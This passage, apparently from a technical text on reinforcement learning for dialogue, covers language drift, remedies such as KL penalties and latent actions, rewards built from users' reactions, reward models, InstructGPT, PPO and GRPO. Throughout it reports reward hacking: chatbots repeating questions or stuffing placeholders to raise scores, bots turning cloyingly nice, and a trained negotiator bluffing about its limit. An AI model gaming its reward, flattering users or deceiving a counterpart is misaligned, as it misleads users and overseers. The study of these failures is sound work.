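Lewis told Snopes that "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." The team wanted bots that could talk to people, so it stopped the experiments in which the bots didn't use English words as people do and changed the training. A Facebook spokesperson said, in eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, that the researchers hadn't set out to investigate inventing a language. According to the fact-checking site BOOM, Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" because it confused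 changing an experiment's parameters with shutting down AI.

The bots may have used repetition as a simple code. Batra's example was saying "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. But a few decoded lines don't show that all the repetition had meaning, since policy-gradient training can also produce meaningless repetition.

### Why a payoff doesn't protect language

Language drift happens when a model rewarded only for an outcome stops using language the way people ordinarily do. In an invented example of how it can start, an agent asks for three balls in plain English with probability 0.9 and says "balls to me to me to me" with probability 0.1. The deal is worth 6 points if the partner understands and 0 otherwise.

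| Partner | Reward for English | Reward for the code | Exact gradient on the English logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, understands only English | 6 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Trained too, understands both | 6 | 6 | 0 |

When the partner is fixed, the reward favours English. If the partner is also learning, it may happen to interpret an odd message correctly, and the reward then makes that interpretation more likely next time. Once the partner interprets the odd message as reliably as its English equivalent, the reward no longer favours English, and noise in the updates can push the agent towards either one. If the agent then uses the odd message more often, the partner gets more practice with it and may come to interpret it more reliably than the English.

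The review *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) describes structural, semantic and pragmatic drift. In structural drift, the grammar breaks down. In semantic drift, words change their meaning, as when two agents both start saying "hat" for a book. In pragmatic drift, the agents adapt to each other until the speaker expects an interpretation that a human listener wouldn't make. Perplexity would detect structural drift more easily than the other two, because "you can have the hat" is good English whatever the agents mean by it.

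*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) tested this in a translation game, using policy gradients to train agents that passed sentences from French to German through English. The reward depended on whether the communication succeeded. Since the meaning should be the same in all three languages, the researchers could check the intermediate English directly, which is much harder in a negotiation.

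With no constraint on the English, it drifted, and the model spread its probability more evenly over words and repeated itself. Adding a language model's log-likelihood to the reward reduced the drift somewhat, but it didn't preserve the meaning and led the model to overuse common grammatical words. Also tying the English to images helped preserve the meaning. A KL penalty has the same limitation as the language-model reward when it only measures how probable the English is, because a fluent sentence can still be the wrong translation.

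Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, proposed a remedy that doesn't need images or a separate model of grammar:

1. Copy the current model, the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher to complete the task.
3. Have the teacher generate examples, and train the student to imitate them.
4. Copy the new student and start again.

This reduced drift and improved task completion compared with the baselines in both a simple signalling game and a translation game, possibly because the student learns the teacher's regular patterns more easily than its odd ones. But the student learns from the teacher's output, not from new human text, so it could still learn an odd pattern that the teacher uses consistently.

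### Reinforcing the strategy and leaving the wording alone

Another remedy changes what REINFORCE is allowed to adjust. The system first chooses an action z, such as "demand the hats" or "accept", and a second network then puts that action into words:

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

The sum runs over the possible actions. Supervised training teaches both parts, but afterwards REINFORCE updates only the choice of action:

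∇J = E[(r − b) ∇log p(z | x)]

The wording network never receives a gradient from the payoff, so it can't learn a private code from the payoff. Credit assignment also gets easier because there are fewer decisions to credit. In an average-length negotiation in the crowdworkers' data, one player chooses about three actions but writes about 25 words.

The actions may be ones that researchers have named, such as proposing or accepting, or they may be latent actions, which are codes that a network learns by compressing recorded replies and then reconstructing them. Latent actions have no labels, but the wording network has already learned, through supervised training, to turn each one into a reply.

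*Dialog without Dialog Data* (2020) tested parts of this design on a system that asks questions in a game about images. Using discrete codes rather than continuous values helped preserve the quality of the language. The variational objective used to learn the codes probably mattered more, and freezing the wording network played only a minor part. Most of the improvement at the task came from learning to keep track of the dialogue rather than from asking better questions.

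The separation also can't fix a bad strategy. A chatbot can still learn to choose "repeat the demand" on every turn, even if its sentences are fluent. And a fixed wording network may fail to express an action that people rarely took in the training data.

### A successful booking in bad English

Task success can be a poor reward even in dialogues that involve no negotiation. MultiWOZ is a collection of written conversations in which one person helps another find and book things such as hotels, restaurants and trains. Its usual success score checks whether the system offered something that matched the request and gave the details the user wanted. In place of a detail such as a phone number, models often write a placeholder, such as PHONE, which a program later replaces with the real number.

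Suppose a user has found a hotel and asks for its phone number and postcode. These two invented replies would both supply the details:

| Reply | Details supplied? | Good reply? |
|---|---|---|
| "The phone number is PHONE and the postcode is POSTCODE." | Yes | Yes |
| "PHONE POSTCODE ADDRESS PHONE" | Yes | No |

The second reply also includes the address, which the user might want later. Training only on success doesn't reward the policy for keeping the words around the placeholders, and adding more placeholders raises its chance of covering whatever the user asks for. In the standard offline test, the user's messages come from a recorded conversation, so a confusing reply can't make the user give up or ask again.

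BLEU would penalize the second reply, but also a good reply in different words. A better use for latent actions is to let REINFORCE learn when to give the phone number while the supervised network continues to write the sentence. The success score still wouldn't show whether the system gave the number at a sensible point in the conversation, so people would have to check that separately.

### Large language models at the bargaining table

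Negotiation training now starts from models that write fluent English and can already bargain. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a buyer. The seller was a fixed copy of the same model. If B is the buyer's budget, C the seller's cost and P the agreed price, the reward for a deal is

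r = (B − P) / |B − C|

A negotiation that ends without a deal earns a reward of 0. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the required format, the negotiation ends with a reward of −1. Training used GRPO without a KL penalty. GRPO is a policy-gradient method that compares several negotiations over the same product.

| Buyer | Reward against the training seller | Deals | Reward against GPT-5.4 | Deals |
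|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3 | 0.01 | 73.4% | −0.27 | 60.5% |
| Trained Qwen3 | 0.77 | 92.0% | 0.41 | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | 0.40 | 91.8% | 0.18 | 91.4% |

The trained buyer still had an advantage against a stronger seller it had never faced in training, but its reward nearly halved and it lost more deals. Lewis and colleagues found a similar drop when their chatbot negotiated with people. The trained buyer's opponents were all language models, so its results don't show how often a person would walk away.

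The buyer also bargained too hard for part of training. In the first 12 steps it learned to open with much lower offers. Between steps 12 and 20 the seller often refused them, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell to its lowest point. The buyer then raised its offers, and after step 30 it lowered them again without losing many deals.

In one example, a bottle of cologne was listed at $70, the buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained buyer revealed its maximum budget and paid all of it, for a reward of 0. The trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25 and then offered $30, saying "I can go no higher." It got the cologne at that price, for a reward of 0.79, although it could have paid $26 more. Reinforcement learning may have made the bluff more likely, but bluffing didn't depend on it, since the untrained seller in the same conversation claimed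 it couldn't go below $30, which was nearly $7 above its cost.

The buyer's English stayed normal in this conversation, even without a KL penalty. Its partner was fixed and expected ordinary English, and training lasted only 60 steps. But Liu, Chen and colleagues didn't measure language drift, and one conversation can't rule it out.

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, found clearer signs of it. They trained Gemma 4 models of four sizes, from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, to sell under contracts with seven to ten terms. Each seller's reward was the contract's value to that seller, with a penalty of 0.3 for no deal and small deductions for malformed turns and slow negotiations. They did use a KL penalty, and the buyers were fixed GPT models.

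At the lowest learning rate, the gain in score over the untrained seller ranged from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.078 for the largest. Raising the learning rate tenfold increased the smallest model's gain to 0.050 but made its writing worse. In 91.6% of its turns, the message to the buyer included pieces of the computer-readable offer, and 53.4% of its turns opened with "I appreciate", compared with 17.5% at three times the lowest rate.

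The gain was also concentrated on one of the two test buyers, a newer GPT model from the same family as the training buyers. The other was Claude Sonnet 5. With only one buyer from each family, the test can't distinguish an effect of model family from a difference between these two models. The average score alone would not have shown the uneven gain or the damaged messages.

The largest model developed a milder habit of reusing the same opening. When trained at three times the lowest learning rate, it began 30.3% of its turns with the same three words, compared with 14.4% for a version trained longer at the lowest rate. The two versions' scores were indistinguishable on the test. A buyer can still understand messages with stock openings or leaked code, which are much less dramatic than the 2017 bots' messages. Each version was trained only once, so a different run might have produced other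 habits.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes three further difficulties: the conversation keeps getting longer, the opponent's behaviour can shift, and a model may accept irrational deals even when its offers are perfectly formatted. Training against a fixed partner makes the opponent's behaviour easier to handle, but the difficulty returns when the model negotiates with someone else.

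### Text that the partner never reads

Training with a fixed, English-speaking partner encourages a model to keep its messages in understandable English, but only the messages that the partner has to understand. Current models often write private reasoning before they reply, and the reward may not directly encourage them to keep that reasoning readable.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied language drift on school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They define drift as KL(h, p) averaged over prompts, where h is the distribution of human language and p is the model's. They prove that training on the final answer alone sets no upper limit on drift, because the reasoning can change without lowering the reward. Likelihood training does set a limit, because the model can't move arbitrarily far from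 its training text without increasing its loss.

That proof concerns what training permits. To test what usually happens, Sullivan and Koller trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and asked other models to guess each final answer from part of the reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow than reasoning from supervised training. Qwen showed almost no difference. It could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after its answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift is more likely when a model has to discover new behaviour, though three small models on one dataset are limited support for that.

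They also prove that any fixed limit on drift limits the highest possible reward. Their measure of drift, KL(h, p), covers the answers as well as the reasoning, so the theorem doesn't prove that a model must write unreadable reasoning to earn a high reward. If people get a problem wrong 10% of the time, a model that almost never gives their wrong answers will have a very large KL(h, p), even if all its reasoning is in plain English.

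In Liu, Chen and colleagues' negotiations, the seller never saw the buyer's private reasoning. The trained buyer still reasoned about the cologne in plain English, describing the $30 offer as a "strong pressure point".

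## Users' reactions as the reward

Users' reactions can supply the reward in an ordinary chat, which doesn't end with a number of points as a negotiation does. People laugh, write long or short answers, show annoyance, and stay or leave, and a program can turn each of these reactions into a number without asking anyone for a rating. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) used such reactions to retrain a chatbot in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*.

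### Seven rewards from a chat log

They put more than 40 chatbots on a website, where people talked to them over several months. The bots had different architectures and had learned from film dialogue or from Reddit, a discussion site. The conversations gave 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply, from which a program computed seven rewards:

| Reward | What the program measures | Weight |
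|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.5 for a question word in the bot's reply, 0.5 for a question mark | 0.157 |
| Laughter | how often the user writes "ha" | 0.153 |
| Words elicited | the number of words in the user's answer | 0.148 |
| Sentiment | how positive the user's answer is | 0.142 |
| Sentiment transition | whether the happiest moment comes after the unhappiest | 0.142 |
| Similarity | how close the bot's reply is in meaning to the user's message | 0.138 |
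| Conversation length | the number of turns, with most of the credit going to the last ones | 0.120 |

The sentiment scores came from DeepMoji, a network that predicts which of 64 emojis would go with a text. Jaques and colleagues weighted each emoji by how positive it is.

Unlike the other rewards, the question reward depends only on what the bot says, so "Where where where?" earns the full amount however the user reacts.

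Live training would have needed a person for every sampled reply. It also carries the risk that users teach the bot bad habits, and Jaques and colleagues cite a chatbot that Microsoft deleted in 2016 after it turned pro-Hitler. They therefore trained only on the recorded conversations, then tested the result on people.

### Q-learning from other bots' conversations

The algorithm was Q-learning, not REINFORCE. REINFORCE changes the policy directly, by making the replies it samples more or less likely. In Q-learning, a network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after adding word a to conversation s, and the chatbot then chooses words with high estimates. Training moves each estimate towards

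r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the conversation after the new word, the maximum runs over all possible next words a′, and γ (0.5 here) discounts later rewards. This target doesn't depend on how likely the current policy was to choose word a, so Q-learning can use conversations that other bots produced. The REINFORCE gradient is an average over the policy's own replies, and recorded conversations would need a correction.

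The case is still relevant to policy-gradient training because both methods try to raise the expected reward, and a reward that a bot can earn with nonsense is a problem for either. An overlapping group of researchers trained a chatbot with REINFORCE, and it exploited the same question reward.

Q-learning adds its own difficulty because it updates each estimate using the highest estimate for the next word. Suppose all 20,000 words in the bot's vocabulary are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error. The highest estimate will then be about four standard deviations too high, and training passes this error on to the estimates for earlier words. A bot that talks to people during training would try the overrated word and correct its estimate. This can't happen with a fixed set of recordings, so the bot drifts towards words for which it has little or no data.

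As one remedy, Jaques and colleagues ran the network five times with different units randomly switched off and used the lowest of the five estimates. In some versions they also replaced the maximum with a smoother function that is less sensitive to a single high estimate (soft Q-learning). The most important remedy was a KL penalty (β = 2) for moving away from the bot's original language model.

### A question in every reply

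Without the KL penalty, the bot asked a question every turn and used all 30 tokens it was allowed. It answered "hey, what's up?" with "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting" and similar phrases. When the user said they did want to talk, its reply began "where did you say to me?"

The question reward explains the bot's questions, but the length of its replies is harder to explain because none of the seven rewards is based on the bot's own word count. One possible cause is that the model overestimates the value of continuing a sentence, but the paper doesn't test this.

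With the KL penalty, the bot wrote fluent English but became constantly nice. It answered the same greeting by saying it was "so happy that you're not alone". Jaques and colleagues noticed this shift in all the models trained on users' reactions, and confirmed it by counting phrases such as "no worries", "you'll be fine" and "really nice". The bot rewarded only for laughter became the most supportive and cheerful of all, but not funny. The KL penalty does little to stop this shift, because friendly phrases are already fairly likely under the reference policy.

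To test the bots, 90 crowdworkers chatted with them for at least three turns each and gave 718 sets of ratings. They rated quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7, so the total can range from 5 to 35. They could also vote individual replies up or down. The last two columns are z-scores, in which 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. "Reactions" combines all the rewards except the one for questions.

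| Bot | Total rating | Votes | Reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, no KL penalty | 11.91 | −0.163 | −0.005 |
| The same, with the lowest of five estimates | 11.07 | −0.068 | 0.005 |
| Words sampled from the reference policy, best estimate wins | 10.58 | −0.228 | −0.050 |
| Q-learning with KL penalty | 13.98 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Soft Q-learning with KL penalty | 14.67 | 0.128 | 0.061 |
| The same, with several models averaged as reference | 14.44 | 0.127 | 0.042 |

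The KL penalty clearly helped. It may have helped more than the table shows, because the printed total of 11.91 is probably a mistake. The five ratings behind it add up to only 10.92.

The bot in the third row had the worst ratings of all, even though it only chose among words the reference policy had proposed. Its Q-network had no KL penalty during training, and Jaques and colleagues think the network's estimates for normal English had become unrealistic, so it chose badly even from a limited set of words.

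### Warmer reactions, lower ratings

The table omits the model that the bots started from. According to a footnote, which gives no figures, the trained bots elicited better reactions than this untrained model but did not get higher quality ratings. The figures appeared a year later in an appendix to the follow-up by Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*. The untrained model had a total rating of 18.59, almost four points above the best trained bot. It also had more favourable votes, at 0.19 compared with 0.13. It was behind only on reactions, at −0.05 compared with 0.03 on the appendix's scale.

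Users found the chatbot worse after every version of reinforcement learning in the study, though the KL penalty made the decline smaller. The paper's claim of a significant improvement is correct, but the improvement is over other methods of learning from recorded data.

The printed sample conversation suggests how users' reactions diverged from the quality of the conversation. The user thanks the bot for its kind words, the bot apologises for no reason, and the user tells it not to be sorry because it "did a good job". Both of the user's messages would earn a good sentiment score, though the conversation isn't progressing. People tend to answer politely when somebody is nice to them, and a reward for positive sentiment doesn't separate politeness from enjoyment.

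For the follow-up, Jaques and colleagues collected a larger set of conversations, with 45,179 pairs left after they removed profanity, invalid input and one-character messages. This time they chose the rewards by computing 30 candidates and keeping eight that were higher for replies users had voted up than for replies they had voted down. Conversation length, one of the 2019 rewards, failed this test. New rewards measured the bot's own sentiment and how little it repeated itself.

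This time 80 crowdworkers gave 600 sets of ratings, after at least six turns with each bot. The table shows total ratings from both studies for bots trained with soft Q-learning and a KL penalty:

| Reward | 2019 study | 2020 study |
|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 18.59 | 16.03 |
| User's sentiment | 15.40 | 14.40 |
| Bot's questions | 14.71 | 14.05 |
| Users' votes | 13.00 | 14.53 |
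| User's laughter | 12.98 | 14.28 |
| Less repetition by the bot | not tested | 15.48 |
| Bot's own sentiment | not tested | 12.05 |
| All rewards combined | 14.67 | 11.30 |

The two columns aren't directly comparable because the 2019 bots started from a better model, which had extra training in tracking sentiment and meaning. The margins of error are also wide, roughly 1.5 to 2 points either way, so the ranking of the single rewards means little except at the extremes.

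In 2019, Jaques and colleagues concluded that sentiment was a better training signal than votes, since people voted too rarely to provide enough data. The follow-up repeats this conclusion, although the bot trained on votes is slightly ahead in the paper's own totals. Votes were sparse in both studies, and the bot trained on them did not receive more favourable votes than average in either.

The bot's own sentiment was among the eight rewards because cheerful replies had received more upvotes than downvotes in the recorded conversations. The bot trained on this reward alone got the lowest rating of any single-reward bot and below-average votes, yet its users' reactions were the most positive of that group, at 0.14. A feature that accompanies good replies in ordinary conversations can stop doing so once a bot is trained to maximise it.

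The combined reward also did worse than any of its parts, though different people probably rated them. Ordinary Q-learning on the same combination scored 12.18, still nearly four points below the untrained model. The largest gap was in diversity, where the untrained model scored 4.05 and the Q-learning bot 2.65. The combined reward included two penalties for repetition, but the trained bots still repeated themselves more than the untrained one. Jaques and colleagues suspect that, with so little data, the bots settled on the few kinds of exchange that had earned high rewards in the recordings.

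### REINFORCE on whole utterances

Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, used a similar set of rewards with REINFORCE. Their chatbot practised on a fixed copy of itself, for seven messages per conversation, since longer ones tended to go off topic. There were no users to react during training, so the program scored the bot's own text:

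- Sentiment: a reward for positive replies, again measured with DeepMoji.
- Question: a reward for a reply with both a question word and a question mark.
- Repetition: a penalty for reusing words from the bot's earlier turns, apart from common function words and question words.
- Similarity: a reward for being close in meaning to the partner's message.
- Toxicity: a penalty equal to the probability, according to a classifier, that the reply is offensive. The classifier had learned from 160,000 labelled online comments.

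The chatbot writes a reply in two stages. One part of the network reads the conversation and draws a vector z of 600 numbers from a normal distribution, which settles roughly what the reply will be about. Another part turns z into words. Ordinary REINFORCE adjusts only the probabilities of the words. Saleh and colleagues treated the vector as an action too:

∇J ≈ R × [κ ∇log p(z | x) + λ ∇log p(y | x, z)]

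R is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow. The constants κ and λ set how strongly each part learns. They subtracted the mean from each reward and divided by the standard deviation, which has much the same effect as using the average reward as a baseline.

The two-level method is meant to improve credit assignment. Whether a reply repeats an earlier one depends on the whole reply, so it is hard to attribute the repetition to any one word. In training, the method did better than word-level REINFORCE on repetition and similarity, and equally well on toxicity and sentiment, which depend more on individual words.

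Word-level REINFORCE did better on questions because it soon learned to ask the same one over and over. The repetition penalty might have discouraged this, but this version was trained on the question reward alone.

A hundred crowdworkers chatted with the bots in two studies and rated quality, fluency, diversity and relevance from 1 to 7. One study covered the single rewards, and the other covered the combination and the untrained model. The totals printed for single rewards don't match the ratings they are supposed to add up, so the first five rows below are new sums of those ratings:

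| Reward | REINFORCE on words | REINFORCE on vector and words |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 13.50 | 12.32 |
| Sentiment | 13.68 | 13.84 |
| Toxicity | 13.44 | 14.32 |
| Repetition | 13.34 | 14.64 |
| Question | 11.23 | 15.48 |
| All five | 13.84 | 14.49 |
| None (the untrained model) | 14.27 | 14.27 |

The worst bot and the best bot were both trained with the question reward. The two-level bot asked fewer questions, and its questions in the paper's samples vary, from what the user does for fun to what music they like. A moderate number of questions seems to improve a chat, and the method that raised the reward further made its bot ask more than that.

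People also talked longest to the worst bot, which kept asking the same question. Their conversations with it averaged 12.98 messages, more than with any other bot in that study. Saleh and colleagues treat chat length as a sign of engagement, but here it evidently measured something else, perhaps attempts to get a different answer.

With all five rewards, the two-level bot beat the untrained model by only 0.22 points out of a possible 28. The paper gives no margins of error, but those in Jaques and colleagues' studies were several times larger than this difference. This suggests that the training changed the bot's behaviour without making it noticeably better or worse to talk to. Such a change can still be worthwhile. The untrained model used a swear word in 1.5% of its replies to 10,000 test messages, and training against toxicity cut that rate by more than two-thirds. However, a bot can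 also satisfy this reward with inoffensive but unhelpful replies such as "I don't know".

The design differs from that of the negotiation models that kept the wording network fixed during reinforcement learning. Saleh and colleagues let the word-level gradient flow back into the part that chooses the vector. When they blocked that gradient and trained the two parts alternately, the total rating fell to 12.24. They didn't test a version in which the wording network stayed fixed throughout.

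### Choosing among ready-made replies

Reinforcement learning can't teach a chatbot to write gibberish if it only chooses among replies that other programs propose. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2018) describes such a system, MILABOT, built for the Alexa Prize, a university competition in which users of Amazon's voice assistant talk to the entries. MILABOT has 22 separate programs that propose replies using templates, collections of existing text or neural networks, and the policy picks one of these replies. When a user reported having two rabbits, the candidates included "Hurrah! Two is a good number of rabbits", a fact about what male rabbits are called, and "bye doggie".

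The policy started as a network trained on almost 200,000 ratings that crowdworkers gave to candidate replies. The longer account, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017), reports that the crowdworkers tended to overrate generic replies, which are acceptable once but tiresome when repeated. The team lowered those ratings by hand before training.

REINFORCE then continued from there, using a few thousand recorded conversations with Alexa users, who could give a score from 1 to 5 at the end. Earlier versions of the policy had chosen the replies in these conversations, so the update needs a correction:

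change in parameters ∝ [p(a | h) / p_old(a | h)] × r × ∇log p(a | h)

Here h is the conversation so far, a is the chosen reply, and p_old is the policy that chose it. If the old policy picked a reply with probability 0.2 and the new one would pick it with probability 0.4, the example counts double. Strictly, the weight should be the product of these ratios over all the turns up to that point. But twenty turns with a ratio of 2 each would give a weight of about a million, and that conversation would outweigh all the others. The team used only the current turn's ratio, which introduces some bias but makes training feasible.

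The reward r also depends on users' reactions. Each turn gets an equal share of the final score, so a 20-turn conversation with a score of 4 gives 0.2 per turn. If the user's next message is negative, the reward for that turn is 0. This is simple and sensible credit assignment. However, because the formula has no baseline, a reply that annoyed the user gets no update, and every other recorded reply becomes more likely, even in a conversation with the lowest score.

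In another version, the team replaced the user's score with a learned reward, a linear model that predicted the score from 23 features, such as the length of the reply, the user's sentiment, and whether the user had just written a short message containing a word like "what" or "stupid". The team trained and tested the model on 4,340 scored conversations. On the test conversations, its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with the real scores, and its mean squared error was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for always predicting the average. The team blames the shortage of data and the scores themselves, which depend on the user's mood and expectations, on speech-recognition errors, and sometimes on a single misunderstanding at the end.

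### MILABOT with live users

Before the live test, the team estimated each policy's score from recorded conversations. REINFORCE scored highest at 2.45, followed by Q-learning at 2.08 and the supervised policy at 2.06. The team warned against trusting this result because REINFORCE had been trained to maximise the same estimate.

The REINFORCE policy had also developed a strong preference for Alicebot, a source of safe, generic replies, so the problem of dull responses returned, though for a different reason. In live use, its replies averaged 1.45 noun phrases, a rough measure of specificity, compared with 1.75 for the supervised policy it had started from.

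In the first live test, Amazon users were assigned at random to one of six policies, with about 200 scores for each:

| Policy | User score | Messages per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, no learning | 2.86 | 31.8 |
| Supervised on crowdworkers' ratings | 2.80 | 34.9 |
| Supervised, then tuned on the learned reward | 2.74 | 27.8 |
| REINFORCE on users' scores | 2.86 | 37.5 |
| REINFORCE on the learned reward | 2.84 | 34.6 |
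| Q-learning in a simplified simulation | 3.15 | 30.3 |

The fixed rule used the reply from one question-answering program when there was one, and Alicebot's reply otherwise. REINFORCE only matched this rule. Q-learning, which was trained on simulated conversations using the crowdworker-trained network's output as its reward, did significantly better than the rest.

That lead didn't last. The team compared REINFORCE and Q-learning in two more tests that August:

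| Test | REINFORCE | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July to 6 August | 2.86 ± 0.21 | 3.15 ± 0.20 |
| 6 to 15 August | 3.06 ± 0.12 | 2.92 ± 0.12 |
| 15 to 21 August | 3.03 ± 0.18 | 3.06 ± 0.17 |

Both average about 3.0 when weighted by the approximate number of scores. Serban and colleagues point out that the users changed over these weeks, as the school holidays ended and more people had already tried rival bots. The later tests had no supervised policy or fixed rule for comparison, so they don't show that training raised REINFORCE's score.

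The short version presents REINFORCE's long conversations as a sign that users found them engaging, but the longer account gives reasons for caution. REINFORCE's users wrote a slightly larger share of negative messages than Q-learning's, and some of the extra length may have come from people repeating a question in the hope of a better answer. The scores can't show whether users in general were engaged, because they come only from those who chose to give one. Conversations without a score are missing from both the training data and the results, and the team suspects that many of the users who left without scoring were dissatisfied.

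## A model of human preferences as the reward

A user's rating out of five depends on their mood and on what they think a four means. Comparisons avoid part of this problem. A person reads two replies to the same message and picks the better one. A network called a reward model learns from many such choices to give any reply a score. It can then score millions of new replies during reinforcement learning without further human judgments.

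### Turning comparisons into scores

The reward model reads a message x and a reply y and outputs a score r(x, y). Its training uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. The probability that people prefer reply y⁺ to reply y⁻ is

P = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two replies have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 50%. If the first reply leads by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it leads by 2, it is 88%. The loss for each comparison is −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the reply that the person chose. When "I'm 16" leads "I don't know" by 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose "I'm 16" and 1.31 if the person chose "I don't know".

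Only the differences between scores matter. Adding 10 to every score would change no prediction and do no harm in REINFORCE, because the baseline subtracts the 10. A more serious limitation is that the reward model gives each reply a single score. If half of the labellers want short answers and half want long ones, it learns to score both the same, which satisfies neither group.

### InstructGPT

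The best-known early use of this method in a general assistant is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps, for which they hired about 40 contractors:

1. Fine-tune GPT-3 by likelihood on about 13,000 prompts with model answers, which the contractors wrote.
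2. For another 33,000 prompts, have the contractors rank between four and nine of the model's answers. Train a reward model with 6 billion parameters on the resulting pairs.
3. On 31,000 prompts without human labels, let the model write answers, score them with the reward model, and update the policy with an algorithm called PPO. A KL penalty keeps the policy near the model from step 1.

Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. But many of these pairs share answers, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same update.

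The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Step 1 accounted for some of the improvement, but PPO raised the ratings further. A separate group of contractors, whose choices were not used to train the reward model, preferred InstructGPT about as often.

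PPO also lowered the model's scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Adding likelihood updates on GPT-3's original training text reversed most of this drop without lowering the contractors' ratings. Paulus and colleagues kept their summaries readable in much the same way.

The reward model matched the choices of contractors from its own training group 72.4% of the time. Two contractors agreed with each other about as often (72.6%), so there was little room to improve on ordinary answers. The figure doesn't cover the unusual answers that a policy may find in step 3. InstructGPT is only partly a dialogue system, because chat made up 8.4% of the reward model's prompts and each training episode ended after one answer.

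### PPO's two additions to REINFORCE

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adds a value network and limits the size of updates. The value network, or critic, predicts the final reward from the words written so far, and PPO uses these predictions to give each word its own advantage.

In the example with three answers to "How old are you?", the expected reward is 0.25 at the start and 0.625 once the reply has opened with "I'm 16". A perfect critic would predict both numbers. PPO can then compute the advantage of the opening in two ways. It can subtract 0.25 from the reward of the finished reply, which gives 0.25 if the reply stops there and 0.75 if it continues with the question. Or it can use the rise in the prediction, 0.625 − 0.25 = 0.375, whatever comes next. The second method is less noisy, but it depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic wrongly predicted 0.1 after "I'm 16", the advantage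 would be −0.15 and training would make a good opening less likely.

A setting called λ controls where PPO falls between these extremes. At λ = 1, PPO uses the actual reward, and at λ = 0, it relies on the critic's next prediction. Using predictions in place of rewards is called bootstrapping.

The limit on updates is for samples that the policy uses more than once. Let f be the word's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the sample. For a word with advantage A, PPO maximises

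min(f × A, clip(f, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where clip keeps f between the two bounds. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a word with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.40. The sample stops pushing the word up once its probability passes 0.48. A word with a negative advantage gets no further push down once it falls below 0.32. The ratio f also corrects for samples from a slightly older policy, which, according to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), makes PPO behave somewhat like off-policy methods such as Q-learning.

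PPO may need four large models in memory at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic.

### Comparing replies to the same message

Sampling several replies to each message gives a simpler baseline. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other replies from each reply's reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipping but drops the critic and subtracts the average of the whole group, including the reply itself. The original version also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

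Suppose the policy samples four replies to "How old are you?" and the flawed scorer from the earlier example gives "why why why?" its undeserved 3:

| Reply | Reward | Group mean | Leave-one-out | Group mean, divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm 16. Why are you asking?" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −1 | −1.33 | −0.82 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −1 | −1.33 | −0.82 |
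| "why why why?" | 3 | 2 | 2.67 | 1.63 |

The leave-one-out advantages are exactly 4/3 of the group-mean ones. With k replies the factor is always k/(k − 1):

rᵢ − (S − rᵢ)/(k − 1) = [k/(k − 1)] × (rᵢ − S/k)

where S is the sum of the rewards. The group mean includes the reply's own reward, so the proof that a baseline adds no bias doesn't cover it. But the only effect is to shrink the average gradient by a constant factor, which a larger learning rate can undo.

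Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. If the four rewards were 0.1, 0, 0 and 0.3, the last column would stay the same, even though the replies would be almost equally good. The policy would learn as much from the reward model's small errors on one message as from large differences in quality on another. *REINFORCE++* (2025) criticises both GRPO and RLOO for computing these statistics from one small group, and proposes normalising advantages globally instead.

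With any of these baselines, training on this group makes the nonsense more likely. It neither encourages nor discourages the good reply, because the nonsense raised the average reward.

### REINFORCE against PPO

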